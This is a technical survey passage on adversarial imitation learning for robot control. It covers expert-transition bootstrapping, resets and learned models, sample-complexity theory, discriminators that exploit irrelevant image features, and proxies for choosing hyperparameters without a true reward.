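A discriminator's reward can also be sparse in practice. Suppose a task requires 20 choices between left and right, and the discriminator rewards only the expert's final state. A random policy reaches that state about once in a million episodes. If the critic also trains on the expert's transitions, it learns the final state's value immediately and propagates it back along the demonstrated path.

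Ren and colleagues also explain why staying near the expert's path is enough. Some behavior may score higher than the expert's under the discriminator's current reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning will search for it. But the next discriminator will probably penalize that behavior, so the search is wasted. They prove that the policy only has to do about as well as the expert, on average, under the sequence of rewards it receives. If the discriminator also learns well enough, the average policy's true return will be close to the expert's.

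*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) also changes the critic's target for expert transitions. The usual target evaluates the next state with the policy's own action, which may be poor early in training. Using the expert's next action instead gives a better estimate of the next state's value. Together, the two changes sped up learning considerably on MuJoCo.

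A critic trained only on expert data has no examples of mistakes. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts the critic's buffer with demonstrations and keeps adding data from the policy. The added data has low rewards, so the critic learns low values for the states that earlier policies strayed into, and the policy can learn to recover from them.

Expert transitions are worth trying when demonstrations are plentiful or the policy rarely reaches the states that earn a reward. With a few hundred demonstrated pairs and an easy task, there is little evidence that they would give more than a small gain.

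### Starting episodes in the expert's states

If a simulator can start an episode anywhere, the policy doesn't have to find the expert's states. In the task with 20 choices, it can start at the expert's last choice, where a random guess succeeds half the time. Once it has learned that choice, it can start one choice earlier, and so on. Each choice takes two attempts on average, so the policy needs about 40 episodes instead of a million.

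*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proved that this kind of reduction in interaction holds generally. With A possible actions and T steps, ordinary methods can need on the order of Aᵀ interactions. With resets, each round needs on the order of T³A²/ε² interactions, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the allowed error.

The drawback is that errors can compound as they do in behavioral cloning. The version they analyze improves the policy only at expert states, so the policy may act badly in the states its own mistakes lead to. A training error of ε per step can then reduce the return by up to εT², compared with εT for ordinary adversarial training. Unlike in behavioral cloning, the policy acts out the rest of each episode during training, so it can learn which mistakes have lasting consequences.

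Their practical method, FILTER, combines both kinds of start. In their locomotion tests, starting half of the episodes in expert states worked better than starting all of them there, probably because the policy also has to practice accelerating from a standstill before it can match the expert's stride. In a maze with a four-legged robot, where exploration is harder, always starting in expert states worked best. FILTER learned faster than the same system without resets on four of five tasks.

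These comparisons count only the steps that train the policy. The discriminator still has to compare complete episodes, so Swamy and colleagues collected additional ones from the normal starting state. The total saving is therefore smaller than it appears from the learning curves. Ren and colleagues add that FILTER's best maze results also relied on expert transitions in the policy's updates. In their maze tests, FILTER without those transitions earned no reward. HyPE without resets did worse than cloning, but HyPE with resets did better. Resets and expert transitions therefore seem to work best together on hard mazes.

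Resets require a simulator that can set all the relevant variables and demonstrations that record them. For the Walker, joint angles are not enough, because the same posture can belong to a stride or a fall. A camera recording of a person rarely contains all the forces and velocities. A physical robot usually can't start in mid-stride. However, the demonstrations don't need to include actions, so resets are useful for recordings that contain only states.

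### Practicing in a learned model

A model that predicts the next state from the current state and action allows resets even when the real environment doesn't. HyPER, the second method of Ren and colleagues, trains such a model on expert and policy data, then trains the policy inside the model, starting from expert states. On MuJoCo, they ran HyPER for 150,000 real steps, compared with a million for the model-free methods, and it did as well as HyPE or better. In the maze, HyPER performed as well as HyPE with resets but used less real interaction. It matched behavioral cloning after about a tenth of the steps that HyPE with resets needed.

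A learned model also helps with the mismatch that a replay buffer creates, because the current policy can generate fresh data in the model at any time. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to tasks with image inputs. One round of its method, V-MAIL, goes as follows.

1. Run the policy in the real environment for one episode and store the images and actions.
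2. Train the model on stored and expert sequences. It compresses what the camera has shown so far into a short vector, and predicts how this vector changes after each action.
3. Let the current policy act inside the model for a few steps, starting from such vectors.
4. Train the discriminator to tell the expert's vectors and actions from the imagined ones, then update the policy to earn more reward in the model.

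Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times for each real episode. The model is differentiable, so the policy update can calculate directly how a small change in an action would affect later rewards.

The policy may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. If the model's predictions differ from the real probabilities by at most α (in total variation distance), and the largest reward per step is R, Rafailov and colleagues bound the additional loss by αR/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, this is 10R, or a tenth of the largest possible return. With α = 0.01, the bound equals the largest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. The bound covers the worst case, and V-MAIL keeps correcting the model with new real data.

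With ten demonstrations, V-MAIL came close to expert performance on a car-racing game in about 200,000 steps. It also learned to turn an object with a robotic claw in fewer than 100,000 steps. Discriminator-Actor-Critic with image augmentation often learned faster at first but then became unstable. On the hardest task, rotating two balls in a simulated hand, only V-MAIL made any progress, and it still performed far worse than the expert.

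To separate the model's two roles, Rafailov and colleagues trained Discriminator-Actor-Critic on the model's vectors, but with real experience only. This was more stable than learning from raw images, though still about 30% less sample-efficient than V-MAIL. The compact vectors therefore account for part of the improvement, and training on imagined experience accounts for the rest.

The model can also reduce the interaction needed for later tasks. After learning to make a simulated robot stand and run, the system received ten demonstrations of walking and trained only in its model, with no new environment steps. It reached 93% of the expert's return, while behavioral cloning reached 27%. This works only if the tasks share the same physics. Rafailov and colleagues also warn that their compact model may be too simple for cluttered scenes or soft objects.

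### Planning with the discriminator's reward

*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) also uses the model after training, replacing the policy network with a planner. At each step, the planner samples many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and scores the predictions with the discriminator's logit. A learned value function estimates the reward beyond the end of each plan. The planner favors the best sequences, carries out the first action and plans again.

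Their hardware test used a small car and one recorded drive with positions and velocities but no actions. They trained every method in simulation and ran the learned policies on the real car without further training.

| Method | Mean distance from the track | Largest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL policy | 0.56 m | 1.29 m | 0.37 m/s |
| GAIL's reward with a planner | 0.37 m | 1.28 m | 0.30 m/s |
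| Planner throughout training | 0.17 m | 0.76 m | 0.70 m/s |

The human driver averaged 1.0 m/s. GAIL's reward was evidently better than its policy, since adding a planner after training reduced the mean error by a third. Training with the planner helped further, although that version also used a different reward formula. The numbers come from the best five laps, and GAIL had not trained reliably even in simulation, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

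The experiment is better evidence that the method is robust than that a learned model saves interaction. For navigation, Han and colleagues supplied a simple hand-written vehicle model, and with it the planner needed less than half as much interaction as GAIL in simulation. On a pole-balancing task, where the system had to learn its model during training, it did only about as well as AIRL. A planner is most useful when engineers already have a usable model, or when the robot may start far from anything in the demonstrations.

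### What theory guarantees

*Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced OPT-AIL. In theory, the required number of demonstrations and the required number of episodes the learner runs both grow with 1/ε², where ε is the allowed shortfall, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many of each.

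Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, reduced both rates to 1/ε, so that halving ε only doubles the data. Their method, Dually Regularized AIL, penalizes large rewards, with a quadratic penalty like that of the earlier method LS-IQ. It also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, which may be a clone. These are the rates, without the factors for task length and network complexity:

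| Method | What ε measures | N | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with log loss, deterministic expert | Shortfall in true return | 1/ε | 0 |
| Cloning with log loss, any expert | Shortfall in true return | 1/ε² | 0 |
| OPT-AIL | Shortfall in true return | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Dually Regularized AIL | Gap in the regularized objective | 1/ε | 1/ε |

A small example shows where the faster rate comes from. Let m be how much more often the expert performs some action than the policy does, and suppose the discriminator chooses a reward r to maximize rm − αr²/2. An error of δ in the estimate of m lowers this objective by only δ²/(2α). Estimates from N demonstrations are typically off by about 1/√N, so the loss shrinks like 1/N. Without the penalty αr²/2, the best r is the largest or smallest allowed value, depending on the sign of m. Getting the sign wrong can then cause a loss proportional to δ, which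 shrinks only like 1/√N. Similarly, the penalty on the policy makes the loss from errors in the value estimates depend on the square of those errors.

The faster rates don't contradict earlier lower bounds, because those bounds concern the true return. Foster and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can match a random expert's return with fewer than 1/ε² demonstrations. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* gives a lower bound on episodes that also contains 1/ε², though this term shrinks exponentially with more demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues solve a different problem, whose objective includes the penalties at a fixed strength. A policy can be nearly optimal for that objective and still fall short of the expert's return.

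Weakening the penalties would bring the two goals closer together, but the required data grows as the penalties shrink. The bound on K, for example, contains 1/(τε), where τ is the strength of the policy penalty. If τ had to shrink in proportion to ε, this term would grow as 1/ε² again.

The table also shows that cloning needs no interaction and, in the worst case, no more demonstrations than OPT-AIL as ε shrinks. Adversarial training can still do far better on particular tasks. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which a wrong action leads to a bad state with no way back, such as a fall in locomotion. To match the expert's later states, the policy has to avoid the bad state earlier, so it can learn the right action even in states missing from the demonstrations. The paper proves that one adversarial method's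 total shortfall stays below a constant however long the task lasts. If the states are unconnected, later steps give no such guidance, and the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length of the task.

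## Discriminators that exploit irrelevant features in images and rich inputs

Expert transitions, resets and learned models only help if the discriminator's reward reflects how well the policy performs the task. This is harder to ensure with camera images. A 64 by 64 color image contains 12,288 numbers, many of which describe the room, compared with 23 for a state-action pair on the Walker. If someone records the demonstrations in the morning and the robot trains at night, brightness alone can separate the two datasets. Camera noise, a scratched gripper or a mug left on the table can do the same. These features are shortcuts, meaning they separate expert from learner data but are irrelevant to the task.

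Suppose a lamp was on during the demonstrations and is now off, so that one pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in every expert image and 0.3 in every learner image. The discriminator can use 40 × (brightness − 0.55) as its logit, which gives 10 for every expert image and −10 for every learner image. Its output D is then about 0.00005 on every learner image, whatever the robot does.

If the discriminator also has a useful feature that adds 2 to the logit for a good grasp and subtracts 2 for a bad one, the GAIL rewards without the lamp feature would be 2.13 and 0.13. With the lamp feature, they would be 0.0003 and 0.000006, so the reward barely distinguishes the two grasps. The logit reward would still differ (−8 and −12), but the discriminator may never learn the grasp feature. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to a learner sample's logit equals D, so it is about 10,000 times smaller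 here than at D = 0.5. More demonstrations with the lamp on wouldn't help, because the expert data would still contain no image with the lamp off.

A discriminator can also come to rely mainly on shortcuts late in training, because the policy's behavior looks more like the expert's as it improves, leaving fewer relevant differences to detect. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) points out that this problem is worse than in image generation, because a generator controls every pixel and can learn to copy the lighting in real images, while a robot arm usually can't change the lighting around it.

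### Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning

TRAIL, a method from Żołna and colleagues, trains the discriminator to ignore differences that are irrelevant to the task. It needs two constraining sets, one of expert images and one of learner images, that differ only in irrelevant ways. The first ten frames of each episode work well because the robot has hardly started the task by then. If the discriminator can tell the expert's early frames from the learner's, it must be using irrelevant features.

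For a batch of N expert images and N learner images, let G be the usual objective, the sum of log D over the expert images plus the sum of log(1 − D) over the learner images. TRAIL maximizes

G(ordinary batch) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(constraining batch).

The accuracy is the average of the share of expert frames in the constraining batch with D of at least ½ and the share of learner frames with D below ½. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. So if the discriminator classifies 90% of the early frames correctly, the second term reverses its training on them. Once accuracy falls below ½, the term switches off, so the discriminator doesn't learn to swap the two labels.

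Under the published rule, a discriminator that gives every early frame the same output has an accuracy of exactly ½, so the reversal stays on and pushes that output toward 0 or 1. Reversing only when accuracy is above ½ would avoid this.

TRAIL also restarts an episode early if, for ten steps in a row, the discriminator's score is above its median for the episode so far. This keeps successful behavior rare in the learner's data, so the discriminator can still use success to recognize the expert.

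Żołna and colleagues tested the method on simulated Jaco and Sawyer robot arms, with 100 human demonstrations per task. The discriminator received single camera frames and no actions. The policy learned off-policy with demonstrations in its replay buffer. Each episode lasts 200 steps, with a true reward of 1 for each step on which the task is solved, so the maximum is 200.

TRAIL reached expert level on all four main tasks: lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block. Behavioral cloning only partly solved lifting. An agent trained on the true reward, with the same demonstrations in its buffer, solved lifting but none of the others, probably because that reward is zero until the task is done. GAIL with early restarts always did worse than TRAIL and failed completely at insertion.

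Two further experiments added shortcuts on purpose. When the gripper was a different color in the demonstrations, GAIL with early restarts got worse, while TRAIL still outperformed the expert. The other experiment placed two extra blocks on the table. This table gives the approximate best reward within 12 hours of training, with and without random changes to the discriminator's images:

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without |
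|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL with early restarts | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift, two extra blocks | GAIL with early restarts | 30 | 5 |
| Lift, two extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

The GAIL discriminator had memorized the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. Its output approached 1 on these demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on 25 held-out ones, while TRAIL's outputs were similar on both sets. GAIL did much better when training episodes started from block positions taken from the demonstrations, because the discriminator could no longer use those positions to identify the learner. This is good evidence that memorized positions caused the failure. Spectral normalization helped only slightly, and GAIL still failed with the extra blocks. The discriminator needs to locate blocks to judge a lift, so a general limit on its flexibility can't make it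 ignore only the irrelevant ones.

A partly successful policy doesn't prove that the discriminator works. Żołna and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward of 1 on every expert frame and 0 on every learner frame, as if the discriminator had found a perfect shortcut. The agent still reached about half of TRAIL's reward on the plain lifting task, probably because the replay buffer contained demonstrations. With the extra blocks, it scored less than 5.

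TRAIL depends on choosing good constraining sets. Using 1 to 20 early frames worked, but results got gradually worse with more, presumably because later frames show task behavior. Images from a random policy, recorded in both the expert's and the learner's setup, worked about as well as early frames. Neither choice covers a difference that appears only later, such as a shadow that falls on the table when the arm reaches the target. The constraint also applies only to frames in the sets, so a flexible network could ignore block positions in those frames and still use them in others. This may be why TRAIL needed augmentation when the table held extra blocks.

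### Image augmentation

Augmentation changes images at random so that the discriminator can't rely on the properties that vary. Żołna and colleagues varied brightness, contrast and color saturation, cropped and rotated the images, added noise and sometimes dropped a camera. Random brightness would weaken the lamp shortcut, but augmentation can't obscure where a block is, which explains why augmentation alone raised GAIL's score only from 5 to 30 with the extra blocks.

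*Off-policy Imitation Learning from Visual Inputs* combined random crops with spectral normalization on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Without augmentation, the method reached about a quarter of its usual score on Cartpole Swingup, where a cart swings a pole upright. On the harder tasks, it needed both random crops and spectral normalization to match the expert. Because the expert and learner images came from the same simulator, these results show that augmentation helps with images in general, but provide less evidence about deliberately introduced shortcuts.

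### Discriminators on learned features

Another way to hide irrelevant pixels is to give the discriminator a short feature vector instead of the image. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis, 2023) does this with LAIfO. An encoder turns several recent frames into a vector, and the discriminator compares pairs of successive vectors. Only the critic's loss trains the encoder. If the discriminator's loss trained it too, the encoder would learn to preserve anything that separates expert from learner, including the lamp.

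A vector trained by the critic may still contain shortcuts, because the critic learns to predict the discriminator's rewards. If those rewards depend on an irrelevant object, information about that object also helps the critic. Liu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Imitation Learning with Patch Rewards*, also warn that this mutual dependence can make training unstable. In experiments by Żołna and colleagues, a discriminator that used critic features did well at plain lifting but not with the extra blocks. Features from a randomly initialized, untrained network worked better with the blocks. With early restarts, that version was the only one besides TRAIL to beat cloning on this task, although it still overfitted.

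Studies have reached different conclusions about whether the discriminator should share the critic's encoder. *Off-policy Imitation Learning from Visual Inputs* got the best results with a separate encoder and found that sharing could be unstable. Liu and colleagues found that a discriminator with a separate encoder often came close to expert level and then got worse. Between 500,000 and a million steps, its score fell from 693 to 367 on Cartpole Swingup and from 547 to 110 on Finger Spin, while the shared version improved on both. But the separate version did better on Hopper Stand and Cheetah Run. The first study used spectral normalization and the second a gradient penalty, among other differences, so we can't tell what explains the conflicting results. The shared encoder takes less computation, so it is a sensible first choice.

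LAIfO learns its features from the agent's own images, so they may not work on expert videos with different lighting. Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024) extended LAIfO to handle such differences in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*. Their method, C-LAIfO, makes two randomly altered copies of the same frames and trains the encoder to give both copies similar vectors. The alterations should vary whatever differs between the expert's and learner's images, such as lighting, so one has to know roughly what differences to expect.

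Augmentation helped C-LAIfO's encoder, but using it in the discriminator's updates as well lowered performance. For TRAIL, however, Żołna and colleagues found that augmenting the discriminator's images was essential. A likely reason for the difference is that TRAIL's discriminator trains directly on pixels, while C-LAIfO's receives the encoder's vectors, which should already ignore the lighting.

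V-MAIL also uses compact vectors, which it gets from a learned model of the environment. Giammarino and colleagues used 100 expert episodes to compare V-MAIL with a simpler method, a version of LAIfO that receives expert actions. The LAIfO version scored higher on all 13 tasks and trained faster on nearly all the tasks where they could compare training times. On Walker Run, V-MAIL was slightly ahead with 10 or 50 expert episodes, so its lower score with 100 may come mostly from instability between seeds.

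### Rewards for patches of the image

Liu and colleagues' PatchAIL still uses pixels as input but limits the influence of any small region. Its discriminator divides an 84-by-84-pixel image into a 39-by-39 grid of overlapping patches, each 22 pixels wide. It classifies each patch as expert or learner, converts each output to a logit reward and averages the 1,521 rewards.

A single pixel lies in at most 121 of these patches, or 8%. If the lamp's pixel lowers the logit by 10 in each of them, the average reward falls by only 0.8, and the other patches can still reward a good grasp. A change in overall brightness affects every patch, though, so averaging doesn't protect against it.

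With ten expert trajectories and five seeds, these were the mean returns after a million steps, for PatchAIL without its optional regularizer:

| Task | PatchAIL | Shared encoder | Separate encoder | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 854 | 844 | 367 | 859 |
| Cheetah Run | 654 | 646 | 791 | 890 |
| Finger Spin | 875 | 826 | 110 | 976 |
| Hopper Stand | 781 | 676 | 762 | 939 |
| Walker Stand | 916 | 886 | 824 | 970 |
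| Walker Walk | 956 | 952 | 945 | 961 |
| Quadruped Run | 406 | 331 | 354 | 547 |

PatchAIL's average lead over the shared encoder shrank from 44% at 500,000 training steps to 11% at a million. Patch size matters, since rewards for single pixels failed to produce a good policy and patches 50 pixels wide could be extremely unstable. Taking the highest patch reward instead of the average also tended to fail, probably because one good-looking patch can hide bad behavior everywhere else.

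Liu and colleagues also plotted which parts of the image the discriminators responded to. The discriminator with a separate encoder responded more to the background in Cartpole, Cheetah and Quadruped, yet it had the best final score on Cheetah. A heat map that highlights the background is therefore a reason to test for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove there is one.

*Visual Imitation Learning with Calibrated Contrastive Representation* (2024) found that PatchAIL took nearly twice the training time and graphics memory of GAIL on Cartpole Swingup. LAIfO reached 75% of expert performance in 15% to 90% of the time PatchAIL took on all 11 tasks where this comparison was possible. It also had the higher final score on 9 of 13 tasks. None of these tasks contained a deliberate mismatch between expert and learner images, so we don't know which method resists shortcuts better.

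*Patch Policy* (2026) also uses patches, but without a discriminator. It gives detailed patch features from a pretrained vision model to a policy trained by behavior cloning, to narrow the gap between policies that learn from images and those that receive exact states. Zhu and Wang's robot arm avoids visual shortcuts because its discriminator never receives the camera images.

### Different viewpoints and settings

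If the expert and learner differ in viewpoint or body, the discriminator can use almost any pixel to tell them apart without evaluating their behavior. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) splits the discriminator into one part that compresses each image and another that classifies the behavior from a sequence of compressed images. A constraint on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, limits what the compressed images reveal about which setting they came from.

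If all expert data comes from one viewpoint and all learner data from another, a code that strictly satisfies such a constraint contains no information about the viewpoint, and so none about who was acting. The method needs some way to separate viewpoint from actor, such as recordings of similar behavior from both viewpoints. TRAIL's constraining sets serve the same purpose for smaller differences.

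*Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation* (2023) learns separate features for behavior and setting. It combines the expert's behavior features with the learner's setting to generate images of the expert in the learner's environment. A new discriminator then compares the behavior features of these images with those of the learner, so it should no longer be able to tell them apart by setting. This requires a good image generator, because the discriminator could learn to exploit errors in the generated images instead.

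### Shortcuts without pixels

Even joint angles and velocities can contain shortcuts. In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) penalize the discriminator if multiplying its output by a constant slightly above or below 1 would improve its loss. They reason that a useful feature should predict the expert equally well in data from different sources, while a shortcut would need a different scale in each. With SAC and ten expert trajectories, the penalty raised GAIL's return on the Ant task from 2,163 to 4,291, compared with 3,292 for a gradient penalty. But returns varied by more than 1,200 between runs, and the task had no deliberately added shortcut, so the penalty may have worked as ordinary regularization. Results in a simple navigation task were mixed.

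Simulated traffic gives a clearer example. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy that controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian in scenes from a large collection of recorded traffic. In the usual approach, one discriminator scores each car from its own movement, the map and all its neighbors. If two other cars collide near a car that is driving well, the discriminator gives that car a low reward too, because such collisions hardly ever occur in the recordings.

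This gets worse in dense traffic. A car with 10 neighbors has 10 relationships with them, but the neighbors have 45 among themselves. With 40 neighbors, the numbers are 40 and 780. Guo and colleagues found that as they included more neighbors in the discriminator's input, its scores varied more and the traffic became less realistic.

DecompGAIL removes the irrelevant relationships from the input. One part of the discriminator scores the car against the map, and another scores it against each neighbor separately, with a weight that falls with distance. Neither part receives two neighbors at once, so a collision between them can't directly lower the car's reward. The policy also gets a share of its neighbors' rewards, to discourage it from causing trouble for them, but this contributed little to the result.

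All versions started from the same kind of cloned policy. In the table, higher scores mean closer agreement with real traffic. WGAN-GP is the usual gradient penalty at interpolated points, while R1 penalizes any slope on expert data and R2 penalizes any slope on policy data.

| Method | Overall realism | Collisions | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 0.7836 | 0.9667 | – |
| Standard discriminator | 0.7674 | 0.9494 | 0.9464 |
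| Standard + WGAN-GP | 0.7723 | 0.9538 | 0.9322 |
| Standard + R1 | 0.7776 | 0.9704 | 0.9370 |
| Standard + R2 | 0.7706 | 0.9484 | 0.9258 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7889 | 0.9837 | 0.9529 |
| DecompGAIL + WGAN-GP | 0.7865 | 0.9796 | 0.9441 |
| DecompGAIL + R1 | 0.7861 | 0.9734 | 0.9493 |
| DecompGAIL + R2 | 0.7840 | 0.9743 | 0.9469 |

Adversarial training with the standard discriminator left the policy worse than the clone. The penalties recovered part of the lost performance because a flatter discriminator's output changes less with any change in its input, including the neighbors' mistakes, but the discriminator still doesn't distinguish those mistakes from the policy's own.

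Once the decomposition had removed those misleading inputs, the same penalties reduced realism. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the sharp boundaries of collisions and road edges. Two cars 10 centimeters apart may be driving normally, while two cars that touch have crashed. If the logit can change by at most 1 per meter, it can differ by only 0.1 between the two cases. The last column supports this explanation, since every penalty also lowered the off-road score of the standard discriminator. But the drop in overall realism is at most 0.005, and a weaker penalty might have done no harm, since Guo and colleagues tried only one penalty weight.

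### Tests for shortcuts

A good first test is to train a small classifier on the first ten frames of expert and learner episodes, then measure its accuracy on held-out episodes. Accuracy clearly above chance means the datasets differ before the task has begun. Accuracy near 50% doesn't rule out that the discriminator has memorized details of its training demonstrations, so a second useful test is to compare its logits on training and held-out demonstrations.

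A new discriminator can be trained on images in which the same fixed rectangle always covers the robot and the objects that matter. If it still separates held-out expert and learner images easily, the background contains features that distinguish them. Masking the background instead shows whether the remaining pixels also separate them. Training a new discriminator is better than masking the old one's inputs, because the old one's output may change in response to the mask itself.

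Swapping backgrounds tests the same discriminator that produces the reward. In a simulator, one can replay the recorded expert states under the learner's lighting and camera settings. With real images, one can cut out the robot and paste it onto a background from the other dataset. Pasting leaves visible edges, so the comparison should include robots pasted onto a different background from their own dataset. If the logit drops by 8 when only the background changes, but by 1 when a good grasp becomes a bad one, the policy is mostly being rewarded for the background. Sohm and colleagues apply the same principle when they change one input and record the logit.

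The most direct test is to have a person operate the robot in the learner's setup, with its current camera and lighting, and complete the task several times. The discriminator should give these recordings much higher logits than the policy's failures. If both get about −10, the discriminator is responding to the setup. It is also useful to record deliberate failures in the expert's setup, where high logits would confirm the shortcut.

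## Choosing hyperparameters when the true reward is unknown

Tests for shortcuts can expose a bad discriminator, but someone tuning a system also has to choose among dozens of trained policies. Researchers usually choose by true return. In *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), for example, an automatic search evaluated each configuration at 10 points in training, with 10 episodes each time, and kept the highest average reward. Someone using imitation learning in practice doesn't have the true reward, because if they did, they could train on it directly with ordinary reinforcement learning.

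Keeping the highest of ten averages also favors results that are high by chance. If a policy succeeds half the time throughout training, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the highest of ten averages over 10 episodes each is expected to be about 0.74.

### Why the learned reward can't rank runs

The discriminator's reward is a poor basis for choosing hyperparameters because every run has its own discriminator. Suppose run A has a sharp discriminator that outputs D = 0.2 on the policy's data, while run B has a heavily regularized one that outputs 0.45. With the GAIL reward, the policy receives 0.22 per step in run A and 0.60 in run B. Run B scores higher even if run A's policy is closer to the expert. A discriminator that has learned nothing gives any policy 0.69 per step, so choosing settings by the learned return favors discriminators that don't work.

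Checkpoints from a single run can't be compared by return either, because the discriminator changes between them. The return can fall while the policy improves, if the discriminator becomes stricter faster than the policy gets better.

### A test of four proxies

Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, looked for a measurable proxy for the true return. They trained more than 10,000 agents on five MuJoCo locomotion tasks and four Adroit hand tasks. They used three algorithms: behavioral cloning, an adversarial method similar to Discriminator-Actor-Critic, and PWIL, which computes a reward from distances to the demonstrations without a discriminator. For each algorithm and task, they drew 100 random configurations for each of five seeds.

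They compared four proxies with the true return:

- Action error is the mean squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's in the demonstrated states. It requires no new episodes.
- State distance is the Wasserstein distance between the states the policy visits and the states in the demonstrations, after rescaling each state variable to a standard deviation of 1. Chirra and colleagues used a similar distance in their search for reward functions.
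- The novelty score uses two randomly initialized networks. One stays fixed, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on the expert's states. Large errors on the policy's states suggest that the policy has strayed from the expert's.
- The learned return is the sum of the rewards that the imitation method itself assigns in an episode.

They then simulated 100 practitioners per algorithm and task. Each received 25 of the 100 configurations, used one of the proxies to choose a final policy, and got that policy's true return.

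| Proxy | Result |
|---|---|
| State distance | Best for all three algorithms |
| Action error | Worse, but at least 75% of the expert's return in some cases |
| Novelty score | Good on locomotion, though behind state distance; weaker on the hand tasks |
| Learned return | Usually worse than action error |

Choosing both the algorithm and its settings by state distance gave an average return close to the demonstrator's on both groups of tasks. On the hand tasks, however, each of the three algorithms did much better when its settings were chosen by the true return than by any proxy. Published scores that rely on the true return can therefore greatly overstate what a user would get. Some policies chosen by the true return beat the expert they were imitating, which Hussenot and colleagues consider an artifact of the selection.

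Action error was a bad way to choose between algorithms. It led to about the same performance as always choosing cloning, even where cloning wasn't the best method, probably because cloning minimizes that error. State distance might favor PWIL for a similar reason, although in these tests it led to returns comparable to the best algorithm's.

Practitioners can also use the same proxy to choose when to stop training. Hussenot and colleagues saved 20 evaluations per run, so each simulated practitioner could choose among 500 policies instead of 25. With state distance as the proxy, this almost always helped unless the task was already nearly solved. With a less reliable proxy, it sometimes hurt, because a larger pool is more likely to include a bad policy that happens to score well.

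Computing the proxies on held-out rather than training demonstrations made little difference, so Hussenot and colleagues suggest that it might be better to train on all the demonstrations. This makes sense for choosing a policy by state distance, but held-out demonstrations are still useful for detecting whether a discriminator has memorized its training data.

### Borrowing settings from another task

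A user could also tune on a similar task that has a known reward and copy the settings. Hussenot and colleagues tested this for every pair of tasks. The averages below come from their results for individual pairs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. "Own" means the settings came from the same task, and "borrowed" means they came from one other task in the same group.

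| Algorithm | Locomotion, own | Locomotion, borrowed | Hand, own | Hand, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.08 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| Behavioral cloning | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| PWIL | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The adversarial method's clear lead over cloning on locomotion disappears when hyperparameters are reused instead of tuned for the task. Some of this drop is probably due to chance rather than mismatched settings, because a configuration that did well once may do worse when run again. Only an entropy term and, in effect, a low learning rate regularized the discriminator, and adding a gradient penalty might have made the method's settings easier to reuse.

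The results also depend on the direction of transfer. Adversarial settings tuned on Ant scored 1.09 on Hopper, but those tuned on Hopper scored only 0.12 on Ant. Hussenot and colleagues note that settings transfer better to easy tasks than to hard ones. Tuning on a harder task does not guarantee good transfer, though, since settings from Humanoid reached only 0.23 on Ant.

Choosing settings by their average score on several other tasks worked better than choosing them by their score on one. But even averaging over all the other tasks in the group worked less well than tuning on the target task by state distance. Settings chosen on other tasks are most useful as a starting point, or when there is no time to tune.

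### Human demonstrations

All the demonstrations in these tests came from trained agents, so the tests don't show how well state distance works with human data. Hussenot and colleagues list suboptimal demonstrations among the open problems. A person who pauses to think adds many nearly identical states to the recording, so a policy that performs the task smoothly will be measured as too far from the expert.

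Settings borrowed from a task with machine-generated demonstrations may also be unreliable. Orsini and colleagues found that the best reward formula changed when people provided the demonstrations, even on the same task.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, studied cloning and other methods that learn only from recorded human demonstrations. They evaluated every saved checkpoint in simulation. Success could change a lot from one checkpoint to the next, and validation loss was a poor way to choose among them. According to Cowling's (2026) summary of the result in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, the checkpoint with the lowest loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best one.

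### Dividing by the expert's score

Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, made a learned reward more comparable across checkpoints. Their method, TDIL, uses a single demonstration and trains a network to predict whether one state can follow another in a single step. It then rewards the policy for reaching states that seem to be one step before a demonstrated state.

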